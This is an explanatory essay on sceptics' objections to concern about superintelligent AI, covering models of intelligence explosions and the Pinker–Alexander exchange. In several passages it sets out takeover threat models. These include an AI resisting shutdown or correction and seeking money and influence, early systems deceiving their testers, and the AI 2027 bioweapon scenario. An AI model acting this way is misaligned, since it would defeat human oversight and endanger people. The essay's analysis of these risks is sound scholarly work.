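# Sceptical Arguments Against Concern About Superintelligent AI

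## The case for concern and the three objections to it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task. Nobody has built it. Some researchers have warned for decades that building it could end in human extinction, and others have replied that nobody needs to worry about the danger yet. Three of the sceptics' many reasons matter most here: that superintelligence is far off, that the first advanced systems will be too fragile to threaten humanity, and that research on the risk today will not apply to the very different machines of the future.

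Andrew Ng gave two of these reasons in a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. A reporter asked Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and was then working for the Chinese search company Baidu, about machines wiping out the human race. Ng compared work on preventing evil AI to "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". In some hundreds of years people might be dying of pollution there, he said, but it would still be unproductive to work on the problem now. He was claiming that the danger is far off, and also that its distance leaves a researcher with nothing useful to do: "I don't know how to productively work on that." The first claim can be true without the second. If an asteroid were due to hit the Earth in two centuries, astronomers could usefully start work on it now.

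Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count, but a terrible war from which people recovered would not. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend; a misaligned system pursues something else. A system can pursue a goal without having feelings. A chess program, for example, pursues checkmate in the sense that it keeps choosing moves that lead there, whatever its opponent does.

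### The case in four premises

Versions of the case for concern differ in detail, and a good deal in confidence, but most of them rest on four premises:

1. It is possible to build superintelligence.
2. Superintelligence may arrive within decades, or sooner.
3. It may pursue goals that its developers did not intend.
4. It could then overpower people, or escape their attempts to correct it.

The practical conclusion is that people should work on the problem now, before such a system exists.

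One of the bleakest versions is *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment for two decades. Its researchers see no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and adding computing power to a machine is easier than enlarging the human brain, whose growth was limited by the width of the birth canal. In the board game Go, programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest in about a year. This example shows little more than that rapid progress past the human level is possible, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, which most scientific and political problems lack.

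The same researchers would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and they would be moderately surprised if it took two decades. This is partly because they think there could be an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems and AI ability grows rapidly as a result.

The third premise depends on how developers make modern AI. They set up a training procedure that adjusts an enormous network of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing goals into the system, and nobody can tell from the numbers what the system will pursue in a new situation. Developers may pick a goal that turns out badly when a very capable system carries it to extremes, which is a failure of outer alignment. Or they may pick a good goal but find that training has instilled a different one, which is a failure of inner alignment. MIRI considers inner alignment the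 more basic problem. It compares training to natural selection, which favoured reproduction and produced creatures with a taste for sugar and fat. That taste served well enough until people invented junk food. MIRI grants that training is much less random than evolution, so the analogy makes a mismatch plausible but doesn't show how large it would be.

The fourth premise follows from what it takes to reach any distant goal. A system that is good at this must be good at getting round obstacles, including people who try to switch it off or give it a new goal. It needs no survival instinct to resist being switched off, because it is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it is still running. Money, computers and influence also help with most goals.

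MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments step in, and they want governments to halt development. The case for doing research holds even if the probability is much lower. Suppose we replace each "may" and "could" in the four premises with "will", and give each premise a 50% chance of being true if the ones before it are true. The chance that all four are true is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%, which is still high for an outcome this severe. So a sceptic has to show either that a premise is very improbable or that the practical conclusion fails even if the premises are true.

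Sceptics use the same arithmetic to argue the opposite. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (Scientific American, 2017), Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, quoted the robotics engineer Alan Winfield, who listed five conditions for disaster: people must build human-equivalent AI; the AI must come to understand how it works; it must improve itself into superintelligence; it must start to consume resources; and people must fail to pull the plug. Winfield judged the result possible but improbable. The chance of meeting all five conditions is 3% if each has a 50% chance, but 59% if each has a 90% chance. The number of conditions therefore shows very little about the risk, and the argument has to be about how likely each one is. Winfield's sequence is also only one route to disaster. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy lists several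 others, including mistakes in design or training data and people building a dangerous system on purpose.

### What each objection denies

Someone who holds the remoteness objection rejects only the second premise and can accept the rest. Ng gave a strong version of it in the 2015 interview, where he said that human-level AI needs "significantly different algorithms and ideas". His evidence was that programs for translating between English and Chinese had been trained on nearly every text that existed in both languages, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He infers that people must learn in some other way, which more data would not supply. If human-level AI depends on a new discovery, steady progress with existing methods is poor evidence that it is near. But it is also hard to see how anyone could know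 that such a discovery is centuries away. Ng's evidence also concerned the systems of 2015 and may not apply to later ones.

The fragility objection is a reply to the fourth premise, but it applies only to early systems. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is among its best-known proponents. He mainly criticises language models, which are AI systems that developers train first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. In an interview for GZERO Media he called them "the least reliable AI technique that's ever gone mainstream" and said that nearly all their valuable uses would need people in the loop for the near future. The strongest version of the objection is that a system that still needs supervision in ordinary work would fail to overpower humanity, because this would be the longest and hardest project any machine had attempted, with no rehearsal and against opponents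 who fight back. The system would probably fail early, while people could still see the problem and repair it.

"Fragile" can mean three things here, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. One meaning is that a system may do well on material that resembles its training data and badly on anything new.

An AI system may also make errors that accumulate over a long task. This matters most for agents, AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal, such as running programs or using websites. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and any mistake makes the whole task fail, it completes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% a step, it finishes a hundred steps 37% of the time and a thousand steps about once in 23,000 attempts. The calculation assumes that the agent never notices and repairs a mistake, and the strength of the objection depends largely on whether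 that is true.

The remaining meaning is dependence on people, who supply the electricity, repair the machines and give permission to act. Shermer quotes Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, suggesting that humans would notice a takeover and turn the computers off. Dependence has little to do with reliability, since a system that makes no errors could still run in a building where somebody else controls the power. Computer viruses have almost no intelligence, yet Yampolskiy cites them as a reason to doubt that "just turn it off" is a practical answer.

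Even if the fragility objection is correct in all three senses, it shows only that the danger is delayed, because later systems may be sturdier. MIRI's researchers warn that the first systems to attempt something dangerous, such as deceiving their testers, will be bad at it, and observers may conclude too soon that the behaviour is harmless. Unreliability does not make a system safe in the ordinary sense either. The writer Cal Newport argues that great harm does not require superintelligence, and he has compared giving hacking tools to long-running agents to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog.

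A person can accept all four premises and still hold the transfer objection, because it concerns the practical conclusion. One form of it, which Yampolskiy associates with the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, is that safety work is impossible without a superintelligent system to experiment on. The objection is stronger if superintelligence comes from a later paradigm, where a paradigm is the set of methods by which people build and use AI systems in a given period. Findings about present machines may then be irrelevant. Yampolskiy answers that many publications on AI safety already exist. That reply misses the point, since a sceptic can agree that these papers exist and still doubt that their results will hold for a different kind of machine.

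Conclusions about AI risk can fail to transfer from older theory to today's systems, or from today's experiments to future systems. Before language models, writers on the risk often reasoned about a machine that maximises a single stated goal, as in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips. Researchers can check whether such reasoning describes a system that learned from human writing, because such systems now exist. They can't confirm that today's experimental results apply to future systems until those systems are built.

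MIRI's researchers are themselves doubtful about this second direction. They hold that many of the alignment problems of superintelligence do not appear in weaker, safe systems, so developers may have to solve them on the first critical try. They conclude that nobody should build superintelligence with present methods. Doubt about transfer therefore supports a relaxed attitude only when combined with some other reason for thinking there is time. Remoteness is the most natural such reason, since machines built centuries from now would probably differ more from today's. Fragility is harder to combine with doubt about transfer, because the hope that people will learn from the visible failures of early systems assumes that the lessons carry over to later ones.

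Yampolskiy lists many more objections than these three, sorting over thirty into six groups that cover priorities, technical issues, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous matters. Remoteness appears under priorities, with headings such as "Too Far", and the closest entry to transfer is "AI Safety Can't be Done Today", under AI safety. Dependence on people appears under technical issues, in an entry about turning the machine off. Unreliability appears only in a list of objections left for future work, as the remark that robots cannot even do some basic thing. Yampolskiy uses "denial" for dismissing the risks of existing systems and "scepticism" for doubting those of future superintelligence, where he concedes that the evidence is weaker. His "AI safety skeptic" accepts the danger but doubts that anyone can make AI safe. He compares denial of AI risk to denial of climate change, so his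 labels reflect his side of the dispute, but his list is still a useful guide to the objections. Other sceptics argue that machines will have no drive for power unless people build one in. Others, like the science writer Philip Ball (2026) in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms.

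### The dispute in autumn 2026

The argument reached a wide public on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He had spent three years on research into training AI models, first at its rival OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that Anthropic's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% and said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Two days later Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepted that people at these companies believe what they say, and that superintelligence will presumably come eventually. But he had never seen a convincing account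 of how a machine with both the motive and the intelligence to kill every human being would do so. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, objected to the framing more than to the numbers, and complained that the industry had set the terms of the debate. Ng called the warnings "much more science fiction than science" and said that the industry stokes them for publicity and to shape regulation, according to Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*. Self-interest is a poor explanation for Coxon's warning, since he left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, as he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). His sincerity is evidence of what people inside the companies believe, but much weaker evidence that they are right. In 2023 Ng had put the odds of extinction from AI at about one in 10 million over a century. Hubinger's figure,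 which he offered as a personal opinion, is at least a million times higher and covers a tenth of the time. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, and the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, continued the dispute into November.

Many of the sceptics take other harms from AI seriously. Marcus writes that AI is already causing harm. He also fears the concentration of power in a few companies, and thinks the talk of doom has contributed to it. Ng worried in 2015 that machines would displace workers much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm labourers. Two years later he complained that hype about evil AI was covering up the problem of lost jobs (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017).

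### What the evidence can show

Theory can show that something is possible, or that a supposed limit does not exist, but it can rarely show when something will happen. Surveys record what informed people expect, though none of those people has seen a superintelligence. Measurements of progress are more reliable, but they cover only the tasks that somebody chose to measure, and extrapolating from them assumes that the trend will continue. Experiments can isolate the cause of a failure in an existing system under conditions that the researchers set up. Systems in use face real conditions, but people are usually nearby to catch mistakes, so it is hard to tell how the systems would perform alone. Some safety research has remained useful after the technology it began with was replaced, but such cases are few, and people tend to remember the successes. Nobody can test a superintelligence's safety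 directly until one exists.

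## Theoretical arguments that superintelligence is far off or limited

An intelligence explosion is the fastest proposed route from present AI to superintelligence, so sceptics who think superintelligence is remote often begin by attacking it. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in the 1960s, when he pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual task. A machine that outdid people at every intellectual task could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but whether it does depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find, which economists have modelled. Other sceptics question the more basic assumption that intelligence is something a machine could have in ever larger amounts.

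### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

The fullest philosophical attack is Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). The hypothesis is that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they are hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people, and humanity's fate depends on them. The philosopher David Chalmers, who defends a version of it, discusses a machine at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

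Ordinary exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor every year, may be too slow to produce an intelligence explosion. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20. Most accounts of an explosion therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which the doubling time shrinks so quickly that the quantity becomes infinite on a definite date. In a model of Nick Bostrom's, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Real quantities can grow this way for a while, but they always stop. World population grew exponentially or even hyperbolically for much of the twentieth century, and in a famous 1960 model it became infinite in 2026. It is now about 8 billion, and in the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites, it levels off at around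 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad holds that a claim this unusual needs unusually good evidence, and he gives four reasons to expect that growth would slow down instead.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad adds that replacing human researchers with machines would not help, because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them.

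Bottlenecks are another reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. If a process has ten equally long parts and engineers make nine of them instantaneous, the whole process runs only ten times faster, because the tenth part takes as long as before. An explosion would need every important part of AI research to speed up enormously. Hardware also faces physical and financial limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips are hard to power without overheating them, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

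Thorstad's remaining reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the things that produce it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance. Whether gains look linear depends a good deal on the scale used. Chess and Go players are rated on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, so a steady rise in points is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad invites his opponents to supply a measure that shows consistent exponential improvement. One candidate now is the length of the tasks that AI agents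 can complete, which has doubled every few months. However, nobody has shown that it measures intelligence in the sense relevant to the hypothesis.

Thorstad then disputes Chalmers's argument in favour, which relies on a "proportionality thesis" that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's evidence is that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that the returns would stay high over many rounds of improvement. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than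 Turing but could not have designed a computer.

Bostrom's argument is more mathematical. He writes the growth of intelligence *I* as a fraction:

rate of change of *I* = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each unit of improvement takes. If the system does the work itself, optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, *I*. Growth is then exponential if recalcitrance is constant. If recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, the rate of change is proportional to *I*², and growth is hyperbolic. To justify the falling recalcitrance, Bostrom supposes that machines have been doubling in capacity every eighteen months under roughly constant human effort. Better software might suggest this rate when combined with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on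 a chip doubles about every two years.

Thorstad answers that the effort was far from constant. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of eighteen, and the industry kept to Moore's law only by using vastly more labour and money. He is clearly right about this, and Bostrom's historical argument for hyperbolic growth fails. Bostrom also mentions ways progress might suddenly become easy, such as a single clever insight in software or a machine that reads the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad finds these either possible but unsupported, or plausible but too small to matter. These arguments support low confidence in the hypothesis, but Thorstad does not claim that they rule out an explosion.

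### A model of AI systems that improve AI systems

Diminishing returns do not by themselves rule out accelerating progress, because the supply of researchers would be growing too. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a simple example. A fixed stock of computers runs one AI system that can do everything a human AI researcher does and writes one research paper a month. After two papers it has learned to run twice as efficiently, so the same computers can run two such systems. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and progress keeps slowing. But if the next doubling takes only three papers, the two systems can write them in a month and a half. If that pattern continues, each doubling takes 75% as long as the last, and all of them together take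 no more than 8 months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress slows only if it gets harder faster than the workforce grows.

The same idea in general form needs two quantities. Let *S* be the level of AI software and *R* the total research effort that has gone into it so far. Assume that

*S* = *Rʳ* and d*R*/d*t* = *kS*

where *k* is a constant. The first equation describes the returns to research: *r* is the number of times that software doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. The second puts AI systems in charge of the research, so that better software means more effort per month. Doubling *S* requires *R* to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), and each further doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. Meanwhile the rate of research has doubled. The time that a doubling takes therefore changes by a factor of

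2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−*r*)/*r*)

If *r* is 1.5, each doubling needs 59% more research than the last but takes 0.79 times as long. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.7 times as much research and takes 1.35 times as long. Suppose the first doubling takes a month in both cases. With *r* at 1.5, the next three take about 24, 19 and 15 days. Software has improved a thousandfold after 4.4 months, and at 4.8 months *S* goes to infinity and the equations break down. With *r* at 0.7, the next three doublings take about 41, 55 and 74 days, a thousandfold improvement takes four and a half years, and a millionfold improvement takes about 91 years. When *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential and a thousandfold improvement takes ten months.

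Moore's law, which Thorstad uses as an example of declining productivity, looks different in this model. Research effort rose eighteenfold over 43 years, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Output therefore doubled roughly five times for each doubling of effort. The comparison is loose, because *r* concerns cumulative effort and the eighteenfold figure concerns effort per year, but Forethought reports similar values for computer hardware, between 5 and 7, and warns that they may be too high. So ideas about chips became much harder to find while *r* stayed far above 1. People did the research, and better chips did not produce more people, so chip capacity did not explode. Thorstad could still reply that transistors are not intelligence, which is now the more important half of his case.

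The loop would also begin with a jump, because computers that can train an AI system can run a great many copies of it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate the size of this workforce. OpenAI has enough computing power to produce on the order of 10¹³ tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In a test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on a run of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will need no more computation to run than today's, which may well be false of the first ones. Forethought points out that such a system might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought.

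### Estimates of the returns to research

Before any AI system does all the work, researchers can estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of people working on it has grown. Forethought collected central estimates for several fields.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of finding the best plan under constraints | 1.1 |
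| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logical puzzles known as satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is crude. It divides a typical improvement of 28% a year by 7% annual growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates. The estimate for image recognition ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought raised its overall guess to between 1 and 4 to allow for improvements that the studies leave out, then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because growth in computing power over the period may explain much of the progress. The final range is consistent with progress either fizzling out or accelerating into an intelligence explosion.

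Other publications do not narrow the range of estimates much. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of automation, puts the returns for software at about 1.25, a typical value across several domains. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, quotes 0.83 (standard error 0.15) for computer chess, the field with the best data. It describes the evidence for hyperbolic growth as inconclusive but recommends preparing for the possibility. These sources do not independently confirm one another, since they draw largely on a 2024 analysis by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

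*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives newer and somewhat higher estimates, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. Chan and colleagues report the 90% intervals as 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the third excludes a fizzle. Ho and Whitfill conclude that the data are weak and the models badly specified, and that experiments would settle more than further argument.

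Chan and colleagues nevertheless worked out what the central values would imply. They used a version of the model that adds a number, λ, for how much research output rises when more researchers work at the same time. Averaging over the three subfields gives λ = 1.40. With that value, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, AI progress is ten times faster after about 17 months, and a year of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks. But λ = 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double their output. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 1 and *r* stays the same, the tenfold speed-up still takes only about 23 months, so the conclusion depends much more on whether *r* exceeds 1 than on λ.

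Estimates of *r* could be wrong for several reasons. The studies measure research effort by counting people who have published papers, and it is hard to know which neighbouring fields to include. They measure the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the size of an automated workforce depends on the computing power needed to run one. Some software improvements work well only on very large computers, so they would not have appeared if hardware had not improved. On the other hand, most estimates ignore improvements made after an AI model's initial training. Economists have also tested the economic models behind these estimates only on growth of a few per cent a year, and nobody knows whether they hold when the research workforce multiplies by a thousand.

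### What could break the loop

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks reappears in this newer work, mostly as a question about computing power. AI researchers learn what works by running experiments, which need computers. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that the answer depends on whether researchers and computers are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, a lab with more researchers can manage with fewer experiments. If they are complements, like drivers and lorries, adding millions of researchers achieves little without more computers.

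Forethought expects efficient software to loosen this limit, because researchers who can train a model on a laptop can run many more experiments. But the experiments that matter may have to grow with the best systems. If they do, Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that an explosion through software alone is impossible. Better algorithms would not help, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for the largest training runs in the same proportion. If small experiments are a good guide to large systems, the limit is much weaker. OpenAI predicted some properties of its model GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. This lends some support to the case for an explosion, but the predictions concerned a known method, and a new method may behave differently at full size.

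Training time also limits how fast AI can improve. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and a better model can't do better research until it has been trained. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that most growth models understate the importance of this delay. If every round of improvement takes a fixed time, ability can't become infinite by any date, however much each round adds. That would require the length of the rounds to shrink towards zero. Ord also shows that ability can grow faster than any exponential and still be finite at every date. This happens, for instance, if the rate of change of ability *A* is *A* log *A*, in which case the logarithm of *A* itself grows exponentially.

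This weakens the most extreme predictions more than it weakens the worry behind them. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects an actual infinity. They expect a hyperbola to fit the curve for a while, perhaps over a very large range of ability, before something slows it down. Ten large steps at three-month intervals would still take only two and a half years. Forethought adds that developers could use their gains to train systems faster. If training became thirty times more efficient, they could train a system with ten times the effective computing power in a third of the time. But *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving systems, warns that a larger gain in one generation need not make the next one arrive any sooner, and that checking the results may take more resources.

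All these calculations concern a time when AI systems do all AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate how strong the loop is now. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They calculate that progress would accelerate without extra people or computers only if each additional point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Based on engineers' reports about their own work, they estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since the arrival of AI agents that write code. So the loop is not yet self-sustaining, although the figure has been rising. They describe the calculation as rough, and people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up.

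### Chollet's argument that intelligence depends on its situation

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, rejects the view of intelligence behind these models. In a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, he argued that intelligence is always adapted to a particular body, environment and set of problems. He suggested that a human brain inside an octopus at the bottom of the sea might not survive more than a few days. He also argued that most human ability lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions, so an improved brain would soon be limited by its surroundings. He added that no individual brain has designed an intelligence greater than its own. He argued from history that civilisation already improves itself, since science produces tools that help with science, yet scientific progress has been roughly steady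 while its resources have grown exponentially. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists him among the critics who expect basic constraints or diminishing returns to prevent machines from quickly escaping human understanding and control.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, replied the same year. Chollet had appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered that this average includes worlds without any pattern. The real world is full of regularities, he argued, and a mind that is good at finding them can succeed at a very wide range of tasks. Humans, unlike chimpanzees, went to the Moon, and they did so with the same kind of brain that had evolved among hunter-gatherers.

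The comparison with chimpanzees is a good reply to the claim that brains hardly matter, but surroundings can still matter a great deal. Humans had brains of about the modern size for more than a hundred thousand years before anyone built a rocket. Chollet's argument is weaker against the AI systems that companies now build, because developers train them on the writings of the civilisation in which he thinks intelligence really resides, and connect them to its computers. His evidence from the history of science also doesn't show what would happen if researchers themselves improved, since science gave them better instruments but not better brains.

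Maciej Cegłowski argued in a talk that human children need years of contact with the world before they become intelligent, that a lone genius achieves little without a society, and that nobody can operate on the part of their own brain that does brain surgery. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* replies that software differs from people in each respect. An AI system that finds a faster way to do its calculations can install the change and restart. It can copy itself, so one computer centre can hold a society of experts. It can also learn from many places at once. A doctor who sees twenty patients a day for twenty years has about 100,000 consultations, roughly as many as Britain's National Health Service provides in 3.6 hours. A year of the service's records would therefore equal about fifty thousand years of one doctor's practice.

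The last comparison supports the reply only in part. No human doctor could read so many records, but the records describe the treatments that doctors chose. To learn whether a different treatment works, a machine would have to wait while somebody tried it on patients.

### Pinker and Alexander on whether intelligence has a limit

Steven Pinker makes it central to his case that any intelligent system is "inherently limited by knowledge about the world attainable only by observation and experimentation" (Pinker, 2026). *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* presents this as part of the first of four arguments, which also describes any such system as a mechanism that is good at solving some problems and bad at others. Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a quantity of power that we can extrapolate from animals to dull people, clever people, AI and finally a superintelligence that knows everything.

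Pinker returned to the subject in a long November essay that opens with an example of the kind of story he rejects. In the scenario *AI 2027*, which Alexander helped to write, a superintelligence cures most diseases and ends poverty, then releases a dozen biological weapons that silently infect almost everyone, sets them off with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker's argument about knowledge applies to this plot, because nobody can learn by reasoning alone how a new germ will spread through several billion people, and a full rehearsal is impossible.

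Alexander answered in October that his position does not require a special theory of intelligence. He argues that OpenAI's GPT-6 is more intelligent than its predecessor GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass humans. He grants that the improvement will level off eventually, but he knows of no convincing argument that it will do so at any particular level, including the present one or just below the human one.

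He also defends the idea of general ability. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise in a single number called *g*. Researchers have found a similar pattern in rats and across species of primates and birds. The same seems to hold for AI models. GPT-6 translates better than GPT-2, and it also writes better sonnets and makes better political forecasts, often without special training in those skills.

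This is a good answer to the claim that a mechanism must be good at some things and bad at others, at least if the claim is meant to rule out broad improvement. It is weaker evidence about how even the improvement will be. Later models have had more data, computing power and work from their developers than earlier ones, so we should expect most of their abilities to improve together whether or not those abilities share a common cause. Abilities can also improve together at very different speeds, so a model could surpass the best mathematicians years before it could run a laboratory.

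Pinker's point about observation and experiment concerns this unevenness. Alexander mentions that an unreleased OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This does not test Pinker's claim, because mathematics does not require a laboratory. Chan and colleagues make a similar distinction between fields. In mathematics and programming, an AI system can quickly find out whether an attempt worked and learn from the result. In biology, it may have to wait for slow, costly and unclear evidence from the real world. Most AI research takes place on computers, so it also provides fast feedback. The limit Pinker describes might therefore do little to stop AI systems from improving AI systems, but it might greatly slow what they could do afterwards.

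The limit also applies to the people a superintelligence would have to outdo, since they too depend on observation and experiment. A machine's advantage would depend on how much more it could learn from the same evidence, how much better it could choose its experiments and how many it could run at once. Pinker's argument against omniscience is sound, but the case for concern doesn't require omniscience. *Pinker on alignment and intelligence*, by the writer Richard Hanania, covers an earlier email exchange with Pinker about a different doubt, that additional intelligence brings diminishing returns. If that is true, a machine could far exceed us in intelligence and gain only a modest advantage from it. This would count against the premise that superintelligence could overpower people, but it would not make superintelligence any more distant.

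Alexander's argument also has a gap, because a quantity can rise at every step and still never pass a given level. The sum ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, for example, keeps rising but never exceeds 1. To conclude that successive models will surpass humans, we need a reason to think that the limit lies above the human level. Forethought gives two. First, humans are probably not the most intelligent creatures possible, only the first on Earth intelligent enough to do science. Second, the first systems able to automate AI research will probably need far more computation in training than a human brain performs on its way to adulthood, which suggests that they could then be made much more efficient. Given these reasons, a limit just above the human level would seem a coincidence. But they concern what is possible in principle, and present methods might stop improving much earlier.

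### Why a slower rise need not mean a distant date

Someone could accept everything Thorstad says about growth and still expect superintelligence soon. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence, and his doubts are about what happens after that. By his figures, an ability that doubles every two years grows a thousandfold in twenty years, without any intelligence explosion. One part of AI, the efficiency of its algorithms, has already grown in a similar way. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the computation needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years. Efficiency therefore doubled about every nine months, while people did most of the research.

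Even if software progress eventually slows, it could be fast at first. In Forethought's example with *r* at 0.7, software improves about thirtyfold in the first year after AI systems take over the research, and progress becomes slow only later. In this example, superintelligence arrives within the year if it requires less than a thirtyfold improvement, but takes most of a century if it requires a millionfold improvement. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, because nobody knows how to measure the gap between an expert-level machine and a superintelligence in doublings of software.

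For the same reason, a high value of *r* would not show that superintelligence is near. The loop closes fully only when AI systems can do all of AI research, and *r* does not measure when that will be. Alexander's argument doesn't establish a date either. If there is no known limit to machine intelligence, progress may continue, but at any speed. A sceptic who wants to show that superintelligence is centuries away would need evidence of a particular obstacle and of how long it will take to overcome. Chollet and Pinker describe obstacles without estimating that time. Estimates of *r* quantify one obstacle, but current estimates are compatible with both outcomes.

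Slower growth would change the danger even if it did not delay it much. Thorstad argues that without an intelligence explosion, risk researchers have more to prove. A single AI system would be less likely to leave all its rivals behind, because others would have time to catch up and people would have time to react. It would also be harder to show that AI systems that are only moderately superhuman could destroy humanity. By his account, even the deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon would probably not do that. These are serious objections to the fastest scenarios, but they are weaker if many AI systems become superhuman together over ten or twenty years, since people may come to depend on those systems in that time.

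Thorstad also argues that if the threat is distant, it may be reasonable to leave it to later generations, who will know more and have more money. MIRI takes the opposite view in its reply to Cegłowski, who had said that piling more data into simple mathematical objects did not look like a recipe for self-improvement. MIRI replies that even if he was right, the case for starting early does not depend on superintelligence being imminent. An early start wastes little if the problem is easy, while a late start could do great harm if it is hard. This comparison omits the possibility that early work is useless because it concerns the wrong kind of machine. It also holds only if early action requires little sacrifice, which is true of employing a few dozen researchers but not of halting AI development. For research on a modest scale, MIRI has the stronger argument unless there is good evidence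 that the wait will be very long.

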